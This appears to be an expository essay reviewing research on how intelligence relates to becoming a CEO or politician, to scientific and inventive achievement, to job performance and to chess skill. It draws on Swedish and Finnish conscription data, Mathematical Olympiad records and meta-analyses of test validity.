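*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers about 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, some 26,000 of whom headed a company between 2004 and 2010. It examines their height, cognitive ability and non-cognitive ability. The army's written test measured cognitive ability. Psychologists rated non-cognitive ability, based largely on an interview, by judging qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

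The table gives the averages, with both abilities on the army's nine-point scale. Company size is total assets in Swedish kronor, and 10 billion kronor was about $1.3 billion.

| Group | Men | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 |
| Chiefs, under 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 |
| Chiefs, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 181.4 |
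| Chiefs, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 181.6 |
| Chiefs, over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 6.21 | 180.7 |

All three traits rise with the size of the company. Chief executives of the largest companies average about 1 SD above the mean in cognitive ability, an IQ of roughly 116. That is close to the average for the best-paid 1% of Swedish men, about the same as for engineers, and lower than for physicians. They stand out more in non-cognitive ability, averaging 1.3 SD above the mean, compared with 0.7 for physicians and 0.5 for engineers.

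Founders and heirs score lower than hired managers. In family firms, chief executives from the founding generation average 5.77 in cognitive ability and heirs average 5.73, compared with 6.29 for chief executives of non-family firms. Much of the gap is because family firms tend to be smaller and in different industries, but some remains when Adams and colleagues control for both. Heirs face less competition for the job than outsiders do, and founders create the job themselves.

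The median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, the top 8% for non-cognitive ability and the top 26% for height. On the three traits combined, he is in the top 5%. His pay is much more exceptional. Adams and colleagues put large-company chiefs in the top 0.2% for pay in the 2014 version of their paper, and the median chief in the top 0.1% in the final version.

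The three traits explain only a small part of this pay. Chiefs of large companies earn about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions in the table, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the traits. The traits account for about a tenth of the pay premium in the final version of the paper and less than a quarter in the 2014 version. Some of that difference may arise because the tenth is a share of the premium measured in the logarithm of pay, while the same results in kronor give a share of about a quarter.

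### Are high scores necessary?

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. The traits are clearly not sufficient, because more than 60,000 men had a better combination of them than the median large-company chief, and only about one in 800 of those men ran a large company.

If a trait were necessary, nobody would get there without it. For small companies, this is false too. Some 38.5% of their chiefs scored in the middle category of the cognitive test or lower, and 17% scored below the middle. The chiefs of large companies come closer to fitting the claim. The percentages in the study imply these numbers:

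| Category on the cognitive test | Large-company chiefs | Chiefs per 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (highest) | 25 | 47 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 45 | 27 |
| 6 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 (middle) | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 148 men scored in the middle category or below, so a high score isn't strictly necessary even here. But a below-average score seems to be a bigger obstacle than it would be if success rose steadily with ability. If it did, a correlation of about 0.27 between ability and success would account for these chiefs' average score, and around ten of them would be expected to come from the lowest four categories, but only one did.

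Education is a likely reason that few chief executives of large companies have low intelligence scores. About 86% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 26% of all men. If companies rarely consider anyone without a degree, they exclude most low scorers, whether or not those men could do the job.

A man's chance of running a large company keeps rising up to the highest category, although the last step depends on only 25 men.

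### Politicians and their brothers

Economic theory gives some reason to expect politicians to be less able than average, because able people can usually earn more elsewhere and so give up more by going into politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction with Swedish candidates for local councils and the national parliament, using test scores available for men born between 1951 and 1980.

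| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Both scores rise with each level of office. Mayors average 0.68 SD above the population in cognitive ability (an IQ of about 110), and members of parliament average 0.84 SD above it (about 113).

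Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other professions using 2011 data, in which the politicians' averages are slightly lower. Mayors scored 6.2 on the cognitive test, the same as chiefs of companies with 25 to 249 employees. Members of parliament scored 6.4 and chiefs of larger companies 6.7. Academic economists (7.0) and doctors (7.4) scored higher still. On leadership, however, members of parliament scored higher than economists, at 6.6 compared with 5.9.

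The leadership score is not independent of intelligence. The army interviewed men for it only if they had scored 5 or more on the cognitive test, and the psychologist saw the result before the interview. A good test result may have made a man seem more like a leader.

To check whether politicians score well simply because they come from privileged families, the researchers compared them with their brothers, who had the same parents and usually the same home. In cognitive ability, elected politicians' lead over their brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. In leadership, it was 78% as large. The brothers scored a little above average, but this doesn't necessarily mean that family connections helped the politicians. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so the brothers of people chosen purely for ability would also be above average.

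The family backgrounds of local politicians closely match those of the population. The average father of a councillor or mayor was near the middle of the income distribution, while doctors and the chiefs of large companies come from much richer families. Dal Bó and colleagues call the representation of social backgrounds "remarkably even", which is fair for the councils but less so for parliament, where about 24% of members' fathers were in the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of fathers in general.

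Men from poorer families score somewhat lower on the army's test, but politicians from these families outscored men of similar background by more than politicians from richer families did. Councillors whose fathers were in the bottom quarter for income scored 0.50 SD above other men with similar fathers, compared with 0.39 SD in the top quarter. This difference helps offset any reduction in politicians' average score from such broad recruitment.

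Parties seem to do some of the selecting for intelligence. Swedish voters mostly choose between party lists, and candidates near the top of a list score higher than those further down. Pay also matters, since leading local politicians score higher in places where mayors earn more relative to other residents. But pay cannot be the only motive, because even politicians whose local parties have almost no chance of winning a full-time post outscore their neighbours.

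### Few posts and many other careers

Very able people rarely lead large organisations, partly because there are few such posts. About 53,000 men in the Swedish company data were in the highest cognitive category, roughly the top 4%. Even if boards had appointed chiefs strictly by test score, the 148 large-company posts would have gone to only 0.3% of these men.

That explains why most of the ablest men don't lead, but not why boards and voters so often choose someone with a lower score. One reason may be that the ablest men prefer other work. Of the 53,000, about 7,600 were engineers, 2,600 were physicians and 1,900 ran a company of any size. Compared with the average man, a man in the highest category was nearly seven times as likely to be a physician, four times as likely to run a large company and only 1.6 times as likely to run a small one. The chance of running a small company barely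 changed across the top three categories, which may reflect the ablest men's more attractive options rather than a threshold above which ability stops helping.

Professions also differ in how directly they select for ability. Swedish universities admit students based on their school grades, so a future doctor has to meet an academic standard that a future mayor does not.

Adams and colleagues doubt that career preferences explain much. Some 18,000 men with better traits than the median large-company chief already worked in corporate management, which could in principle lead to the top job. Many may not have wanted it, given the pressure and publicity. But if only one in 50 did, there would still have been 360 willing candidates for 148 posts, so a lack of interest did not force boards to choose men with lower scores. The researchers suggest that relevant experience, the right connections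 and a lucky early internship may matter more.

### What the job selects for

Boards also look for more than intelligence. Adams and colleagues estimated how well non-cognitive ability, cognitive ability and height each predict that a man will become a chief executive, holding the other two constant. Non-cognitive ability received 58% of the total weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. One standard deviation of non-cognitive ability therefore counts as much as about 29 IQ points, and one centimetre of height as much as about 0.9.

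With these weights, a man of average height and average non-cognitive ability would need an IQ of about 157 to match the typical large-company chief. Few men with an IQ that high are average in the other traits, because the traits tend to go together. In the data on politicians, the cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34. If that relation is linear, men with an IQ of 145 are on average about 1 SD above the mean in leadership. The typical man with a very high IQ therefore has a good combination of traits for the job, but so do thousands of other men competing for it whose combination is equally good.

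The weights probably understate how much intelligence matters in large companies, because 84% of the chief executives in the data ran small ones. Among the chief executives, cognitive ability predicts company size about as well as non-cognitive ability does, and it predicts pay slightly better. The weight for height may partly reflect differences in upbringing, health or confidence between taller and shorter men, so it doesn't prove that boards care about height.

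### Can a leader be too clever for the followers?

In the explanation so far, very intelligent people are good candidates who face strong competition. A more pessimistic theory holds that their intelligence makes them less suitable, because other people can't understand them. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published four models of influence in groups in 1985 and describes them in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the reasoning behind them. The models use an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16.

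In the first model, influence depends on the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader. Raising the leader's IQ from 100 to 116 increases that share from 50% to 84%. Another 16 points increase it to 98%, and further gains in IQ add almost nothing.

The second model assumes that people can understand a leader only if the leader is no more than 1 SD more intelligent than they are. A leader with an IQ of 108 has influence over everyone between 92 and 108, about 38% of the population, which is the largest share for any IQ.

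The third model subtracts the people who are more intelligent than the leader, since they can find fault with the leader's ideas:

influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

Here x is the leader's distance above the group's mean in SDs, and Φ(x) is the share of the group below that point. The first bracket is the share who understand the leader despite being less intelligent, and the second is the share of potential critics. The expression is largest when x = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which gives an IQ of 119.

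| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent than the leader (model 1) | Of these, able to understand (model 2) | After subtracting critics (model 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | −16% |
| 108 | 69% | 38% | 7% |
| 119 | 88% | 31% | 19% |
| 132 | 98% | 14% | 11% |
| 148 | 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

In the fourth model, groups can have different average IQs, and the best leader scores 8 to 20 points above the group's average. Someone with an IQ of 148 would have little influence over the general public but could be an ideal leader for a research team that averages 130.

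If very intelligent leaders can explain themselves simply, listeners still understand them, and more intelligence never reduces influence. Antonakis and colleagues reply that simplified language may sound condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to the others. The sharp limit of 1 SD is also an assumption. Understanding probably declines gradually and depends on the subject.

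We can't tell from leaders' average scores whether being hard to understand holds back very intelligent leaders. Swedish members of parliament average about 113 and large-company chiefs about 116, not far from the optimum of 119, but a modest correlation between ability and success would produce similar averages even if everyone understood the leaders easily.

Antonakis and colleagues therefore tested the theory directly by studying 379 mid-level managers in 30 countries, most of them from seven multinational companies. A total of 2,905 subordinates, peers and superiors rated the managers' behaviour, including how well they inspired people, set strategy and helped others reach their goals. The managers also took a 12-minute intelligence test, but only 171 had complete data. The average IQ was about 111.

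The researchers estimated that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124. Ratings actually peaked at about 120 and then fell. This pattern was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with good leadership. According to the British Psychological Society, the decline was clear beyond an IQ of 128. The most intelligent managers scored lower on the good kinds of behaviour, but they did not show more of the harmful kinds, such as avoiding responsibility.

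The evidence for the decline comes from very few people. If the scores followed the normal curve, only about 14 of the 171 managers had an IQ above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which always turns down somewhere, so ratings that rose and then levelled off could have produced a similar curve. On average, allowing for the bend explained only about 3% more of the variation in ratings.

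Berkson's paradox, the selection effect that can make Nobel laureates look like slow starters, may also contribute if companies promote some people for exceptional intelligence despite poor social skills, and others for exceptional social skills despite lower intelligence. The researchers controlled for personality, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

The ratings also measure how people perceive leaders, not what the leaders achieve. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly on results. But the University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* raises the possibility that poor ratings from colleagues keep very intelligent people out of senior jobs they would do well.

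Antonakis and colleagues cite research by Simonton in which more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but won election by narrower margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

The Swedish company data offer little support for a penalty for very high intelligence. The chance of running a large company rises with cognitive ability, and Adams and colleagues found that chiefs' pay also rises with it, in roughly a straight line. To see whether excessive intelligence might be a handicap, they split the highest category into four groups, each about 1% of the population, and the straight line still fitted well. These men had already become chiefs, so there could still be a penalty earlier in their careers. The fourth model could also explain the result, if senior managers are intelligent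 enough to follow a very intelligent chief. But a general rule that leaders become less effective above an IQ of 120 looks unlikely.

### How far the Swedish results apply

The army tested only men, so these scores don't cover female leaders. Women held about a quarter of mayoralties and 42% of seats in parliament in the period studied by Dal Bó and colleagues. Using a measure of earning power that covers both sexes, they found that female politicians stood out from other women at least as much as male politicians did from other men.

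The company data also leave out banks, insurance companies and chief executives who never took the Swedish army's test, including most who grew up abroad. The oldest men in the study turned 59 in 2010, so it misses chief executives in their sixties. Sweden's largest companies are also smaller on average than those in the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest American firms. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that 39% of Fortune 500 chief executives attended a university whose entrance scores probably placed them in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, only 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4%. American chief executives may be more intelligent, but elite universities also admit people for other reasons, so attendance is a much less direct measure than a test score.

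Dal Bó and colleagues likewise caution against extending their results to other countries. Sweden has strong parties and publicly funded campaigns, and its local candidates need almost no money of their own. Where candidates have to raise large sums or become famous first, elections may select for different qualities.

### Holding office and changing society

Reaching a high position is also an incomplete measure of influence. Adams and colleagues followed nearly 1,700 executives who moved between companies, looking for lasting differences in how they managed, such as how much they borrowed or invested. The three traits and the year of enlistment together explained no more than about 3% of these differences. More intelligent chief executives borrowed somewhat more, and their companies were slightly less profitable. The researchers suggest that struggling companies may look for more able chief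 executives, in which case profits were low before they were hired.

Even a ruler's fame can depend more on events than on ability. Simonton studied 342 European monarchs who inherited the throne and attributed about two-thirds of the variation in their fame to the number of important events during their reigns. Events largely outside a monarch's control counted about as much as those within it. Intelligence was also related to fame, but explained only part of it.

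People can change society without governing anyone. William Shockley, one of the two future laureates whom Terman turned away, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, the basic component of modern electronics. The transistor has probably changed daily life more than the decisions of most presidents and prime ministers. Most scientists and engineers have nothing like that effect, whereas an ordinary member of parliament helps pass laws that bind millions of people, so it is hard to say which career gives the average person more influence. Among the Swedish men in the highest test category, engineers and physicians outnumbered large-company chiefs by about 400 to one, so very little of what these men contributed to their country came from running its biggest companies.

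## In which kinds of work does extra ability pay most?

Success in running a company or a country depends on many things besides ability. A mathematician or an inventor can sometimes succeed just by solving a problem that defeats everyone else, so we might expect extra ability to increase achievement more in those fields.

### Olympiad contestants who became mathematicians

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country can enter up to six school pupils. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule counted the mathematical publications and citations, up to 2015, of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour given by invitation, and who had won a Fields Medal, one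 of the highest prizes in mathematics.

| Outcome | Average for all contestants | Gain for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point |
| Publications | about 3 | 2.6% |
| Citations | about 34 | 4.3% |
| Speaker at the Congress | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

The average score was 16, with an SD of 11. Scoring one SD higher therefore went with about a third more publications and 60% more citations. The gains were proportionally larger for rarer achievements. Relative to the average contestant's chances, one more point raised the chance of a PhD by about a twentieth, of speaking at the Congress by a tenth, and of a Fields Medal by about a seventh. The Fields Medal figure is imprecise because only nine or ten contestants (0.2%) won one.

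Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a PhD in mathematics published only modestly more than graduates of the ten best mathematics departments, but they were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang report in *Finding Young Einsteins* that success in teenage science Olympiads is also a strong sign of exceptional scientific talent.

These are steep returns among people who were nearly all far above average to begin with. But an Olympiad score, unlike an IQ score, measures how well someone of about 18 solves a particular kind of problem, often after years of training. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of that skill is innate and how much comes from practice.

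The same records show how much the returns to ability depend on where someone is born. Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations than those from rich countries (differences of 0.34 and 0.56 in logarithms). They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a PhD in mathematics. The gap in publications was about as large as the gap between contestants whose scores differed by 12 points, which is more than one SD.

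Agarwal and Gaule could not establish the cause. Poor countries have weaker universities, and a gifted student without money may need a better-paid career. Some contestants may have entered mainly to win a university place. Those from poor countries may also have trained harder, so that their scores overstated their ability, though training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries. Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than others to be academics in another subject, so they had not simply moved to a different science.

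The gap probably understates the effect of birthplace, because it leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists.

### Who becomes an inventor in Finland?

In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked Finnish army test results to patents for a whole population of men. About 7% of the men with the top score on the visuospatial part, which tests reasoning about shapes and patterns, became inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median. This is in line with the patent records of the gifted Americans in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, but that study included only people who had entered a talent search.

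Agarwal and Gaule nonetheless describe the Finnish correlation between test scores and invention as relatively weak. Both descriptions can be right, because few men at any level of ability become inventors. If 5% of men had the top score, and 7% of those men became inventors compared with 1% of all other men, the correlation between having the top score and being an inventor would be only about 0.12.

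Ability seems to matter more for invention than for some other demanding careers. In an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66% of the explained variation in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. Parents' education is the main influence for doctors (40%) and lawyers (53%). Family background therefore does more to determine who becomes a doctor, but this doesn't mean doctors are less able than inventors. In the Swedish data, physicians scored higher than engineers. The percentages cover only the variation that the statistical model could explain, which may be a small part of the whole.

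Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age to account for upbringing, and the effect of IQ remained. They also found that a high IQ increased the chance of becoming an inventor more for men whose fathers had higher incomes. As with the Olympiad contestants, equally able people achieved less when they had fewer opportunities, so some of the most able sons of poor fathers probably never invented what they could have.

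### Ability tests in ordinary jobs

Psychologists describe how well a test predicts performance in ordinary jobs by its validity, which is the correlation between workers' test scores and some measure of how well they work, usually a supervisor's rating.

The best-known evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the United States Employment Service tried out on workers in hundreds of occupations. *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) lists the results by job complexity.

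| Type of job | Observed validity | After the older correction | After a newer, larger correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Setting up complex machinery | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technical and skilled | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, whichever column one uses, but psychologists have argued for years about how strong the relationship is.

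The corrections deal with two problems. Supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and this unreliability weakens any correlation with their ratings. Range restriction weakens it further if employees vary less in ability than applicants. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter corrected for both and estimated the correlation at 0.51, which was the standard figure for two decades. Their later review, *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), argues that ability predicts job performance better than any other trait, and better than experience.

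In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31. They accepted the formula that corrects for range restriction but argued that researchers had applied it to the wrong studies. Range restriction can be severe when an employer uses the test to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do.

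The estimated validity for technical and skilled jobs depends heavily on how much more ability varies among applicants than among employees. The observed validity is 0.26. If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the value both sides have used, correcting for it raises the validity to 0.34. Hunter estimated that ability varied about 50% more among applicants, and correcting for that difference raises the validity to about 0.47. If the true difference is 6%, the second correction raises it only to 0.35.

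Ones and Viswesvaran reply that Hunter's estimate came from actual test results for each job, whereas Sackett and colleagues had reasoned from how such studies usually work. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that people drift towards jobs that suit their ability, which narrows the range of ability within each job even if no employer uses a test. He also notes that the 0.51 figure was for jobs of medium complexity, while 0.31 combines jobs of all kinds.

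Hunter had used the older half of the Employment Service's studies. In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated his calculation on the newer half, with about 38,000 people in each half. After adjusting for the narrower range of people who apply for any one job, they got the difference of 6%. Their reply is strong because the two sets of studies followed the same procedures, but it doesn't explain why the older and newer results differ, and Kulikowski's point about job complexity still stands. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues have since joined Ones and Viswesvaran in arguing for continued use of the tests (*In defence of cognitive ability testing*, 2025).

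Recent studies give lower figures still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a validity of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. A worker 2 SD above the mean in ability should on average perform better than about 85% of colleagues if the validity is 0.51, but only about 67% if it is 0.22. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now have the highest average validity, at 0.42. These results contradict the view that ability is by far the best predictor of success, at least when success is measured by supervisors' ratings.

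The link with job complexity is better supported than any of these levels, because it appears in the observed correlations, before any correction for range restriction. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, re-examined the Employment Service's original reports and found validities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.32 for jobs of high, medium and low complexity. Earlier estimates were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.39. But all of these figures come from the same American testing programme, and most of its data are at least 50 years old.

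Validity alone also understates how much the benefit of extra ability differs between jobs, because it measures how closely performance follows ability but not how much output varies between workers. Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated in 1990 that the SD of workers' output is about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Multiplying these figures by Salgado and Moscoso's validities gives gains of about 6%, 14% and 24% of average output for one extra SD of ability. If the true validities were half as large, the gains would be 3%, 7% and 12%, still four times as large in the most complex jobs as in the simplest.

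The benefit of extra ability also depends on how performance is measured. In jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso report validities of 0.64 for grades in training, 0.55 for work samples (tests in which people carry out part of the job), 0.44 for supervisors' ratings and 0.37 for production records. Production records depend more on effort than work samples do, because they cover what people do week after week rather than what they can do when they try hard for an hour.

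### Skill and intelligence in chess

Chess shows why steep returns to skill need not mean steep returns to intelligence. Players have a rating, called an Elo rating after its inventor, that goes up when they win and down when they lose. The gap between two ratings, D, predicts how the stronger player will do:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. Someone rated 2,450 is good enough to be an international master and would beat almost any club player. But in 100 games against an opponent rated 2,850, about the level of the world's best player in recent years, this master could expect only about 9 points.

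Intelligence is only modestly related to chess skill. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined half a century of research and found that chess skill correlates at 0.24 with reasoning ability, 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with mental speed and 0.22 with general knowledge. The correlation was highest for numerical ability, at 0.35. One might expect visuospatial ability to matter most, but its correlation was only 0.13.

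Suppose chess players' ratings have an SD of 300 points and correlate at 0.24 with IQ. Players with an IQ of 115 will then average 72 points more than players with an IQ of 100 (0.24 × 300), and a 72-point lead gives an expected score of 0.60. Two groups of players would have to differ by about 83 IQ points to be 400 rating points apart on average. Yet about a third of pairs of players with the same IQ would be at least 400 rating points apart, because of differences in practice, coaching, age and other factors.

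Where intelligence affects results only through skill, its return is the product of two steps:

return to intelligence = skill gained per unit of intelligence × return to skill

In chess, achievement rises very steeply with skill, but skill rises only slightly with intelligence. Agarwal and Gaule's study of the Mathematical Olympiad likewise measured the return to problem-solving skill at about age 18, and the return to IQ could be a good deal smaller.

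The correlation of 0.24 may underestimate how much intelligence contributes. Among ranked players, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14, and the link was stronger among children and weaker players. One explanation is that intelligent people learn chess faster, but others catch up with enough practice. Another is a selection effect known as Berkson's paradox. People who are bad at chess tend to give it up, so the less intelligent players who remain are often unusually dedicated. Even so, Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) points out that the link is strong enough to count against the theory that expertise comes only from training.

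### What makes returns steep or flat?

These studies use different tests and outcomes, so their results don't give a precise ranking of occupations. But they suggest that several features of work make extra ability more useful.

Extra ability makes a large difference when one person has to solve the whole problem. If a warehouse loses a worker who packs 20% more boxes than average, it can make up the output by hiring slightly more people. But a hundred competent mathematicians may not be able to replace one who can prove a difficult theorem. Agarwal and Gaule found that points scored on the hardest Olympiad problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, as we would expect if success in research depends on solving problems that others can't.

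Quick and clear feedback also helps, because it lets people turn ability into skill. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan worked, and a programmer often learns within seconds. A minister who reforms the schools may wait 20 years for the results, and even then won't know how much was due to the reform. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable expert judgement only where events follow regular patterns and they have a chance to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares and making long-range political forecasts do not, so greater intelligence can't help people learn reliable judgement from experience in those fields.

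In some markets, small differences in skill produce enormous differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen traced this to two conditions in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). First, customers must regard a less talented performer as a poor substitute for a better one, since hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one great singer. Second, the best performer must be able to serve many more customers at little extra cost. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so if most listeners slightly prefer one singer, that singer can sell to nearly all of them. A surgeon who is slightly better than the rest can charge more but can still operate on only a few patients a day.

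In Rosen's model, the best singer's income is a poor measure of how much the singer's extra talent is worth to listeners. If that singer retired, listeners would turn to the next best and might hardly notice the difference. Extra ability can therefore raise a person's income very steeply while barely improving what other people get.

Chance also matters a lot in superstar markets. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in an experiment published in 2006, in which more than 14,000 people visited a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors chose what to download without knowing what others had chosen, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed them how often their own group had downloaded each song. All eight groups began with the same songs and no downloads.

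When people could see others' choices, the most popular songs became more popular, but it was harder to predict which songs those would be. One song that ranked 26th for appeal came first in one group and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But a song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five. The songs were all by little-known bands and may have been close in quality, so chance might matter less where quality varies more.

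Repetition reduces the role of chance. If a chess player with a 100-point rating lead wins 64% of games, with no draws, that player will win a 25-game match about 93% of the time. A scientist who writes 100 papers or a trader who makes thousands of small trades is in a similar position. Someone who founds one company or runs once for president gets only one try, so even a large advantage in ability may not show in the result.

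Finally, extra ability tends to help less where success depends on other people's consent. Sackett and colleagues mention the growth of teamwork as one reason ability tests predict job performance only weakly in recent studies, since supervisors now also judge how well people cooperate. Ones and Viswesvaran disagree, arguing that jobs have become more complex and should therefore reward ability more. Both changes could be happening at once, with ability mattering more for the technical part of a job and less for the overall rating.

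Leadership depends more than other kinds of work on other people's consent. A correct proof remains correct even if other mathematicians dislike the person who wrote it. But a finance minister who designs a better tax system achieves nothing until parliament passes it, and many members may have good reasons to vote against it.

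## What does achievement need besides intelligence?

Most achievements need several things at once, as a tax reform needs both a good design and votes. How much extra intelligence helps depends on how those things combine. If they add up, strength in one makes up for weakness in another, but if they multiply, one serious weakness can cancel all the strengths.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, whom Terman's team had turned away as a child, argued in a 1957 paper that scientific productivity depends on several factors multiplied together. He had counted the publications and patents of researchers at Bell Laboratories and other institutions. Most had produced little and a few a great deal, according to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post about the paper. The best produced at least ten times as much as the average researcher but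 earned at most about twice as much, so Shockley thought laboratories should hire them even at double the usual pay.

To explain such large differences, Shockley listed eight things a researcher has to do to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist in making changes. He treated each as a hurdle with its own chance of success, p. A person's output is then proportional to the product of the eight chances:

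output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

A researcher who is 50% better than average in all eight abilities produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much as the average researcher. Someone whose chance at any one hurdle is close to zero produces almost nothing, however good the other seven are. The table compares this with a model in which output depends on the average of the eight abilities. The average researcher scores 1 in both models.

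| Researcher | Abilities multiply | Abilities average out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% better at all eight | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| Three times as good at one, average at the rest | 3 | 1.25 |
| Three times as good at one, a tenth as good at another | 0.3 | 1.14 |

Someone who is extreme in only one ability does better when abilities are multiplied than when they are averaged, as long as the other abilities are ordinary. Multiplication greatly lowers the result only for people with a serious weakness. But the specialist in the table falls far short of the researcher who is fairly good at everything in both models.

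If the factors are chances of success, extreme ability at one hurdle is worth even less, because no chance can exceed 100%. Suppose the average researcher clears each hurdle two times in three. Someone who never fails at one hurdle but is average at the rest will produce only 1.5 times as much as the average researcher. More ability at that hurdle can't help, because the other seven are now the bottleneck. Some steps have no such limit, though, since a scientist can have ten times as many good ideas as a colleague.

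Intelligence probably helps with several of the hurdles. If it made a person 20% better at choosing problems, working on them, recognising results and writing, their output would roughly double (1.2⁴ is about 2.07). Intelligence less obviously helps people take criticism well or resubmit a rejected paper.

The unequal output that Shockley found is only weak evidence for his model, because cumulative advantage can produce the same pattern. Readers of the blog post raise this objection, and its author concedes they may be right.

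### Do traits multiply in ordinary jobs?

Wages allow a more direct test. If two traits each multiply pay by a fixed factor, their effects add up in the logarithm of pay. If the traits also strengthen each other's effects, people high in both will earn more than that sum predicts.

*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) examined how cognitive and social skills relate to wages, using a survey of Americans who were between 14 and 22 in 1979. An army entrance test measured cognitive skill. The measure of social skill was cruder, combining how sociable people said they were with whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school. One standard deviation (SD) of cognitive skill was associated with about 21% higher hourly wages, and one SD of social skill with about 5% higher wages among people with equal cognitive scores. The wage gain from cognitive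 skill was also slightly larger for people with better social skills. Deming estimates that an extra SD of cognitive skill raises wages by roughly 17% for someone 2 SD below average in social skill and by 24% for someone 2 SD above.

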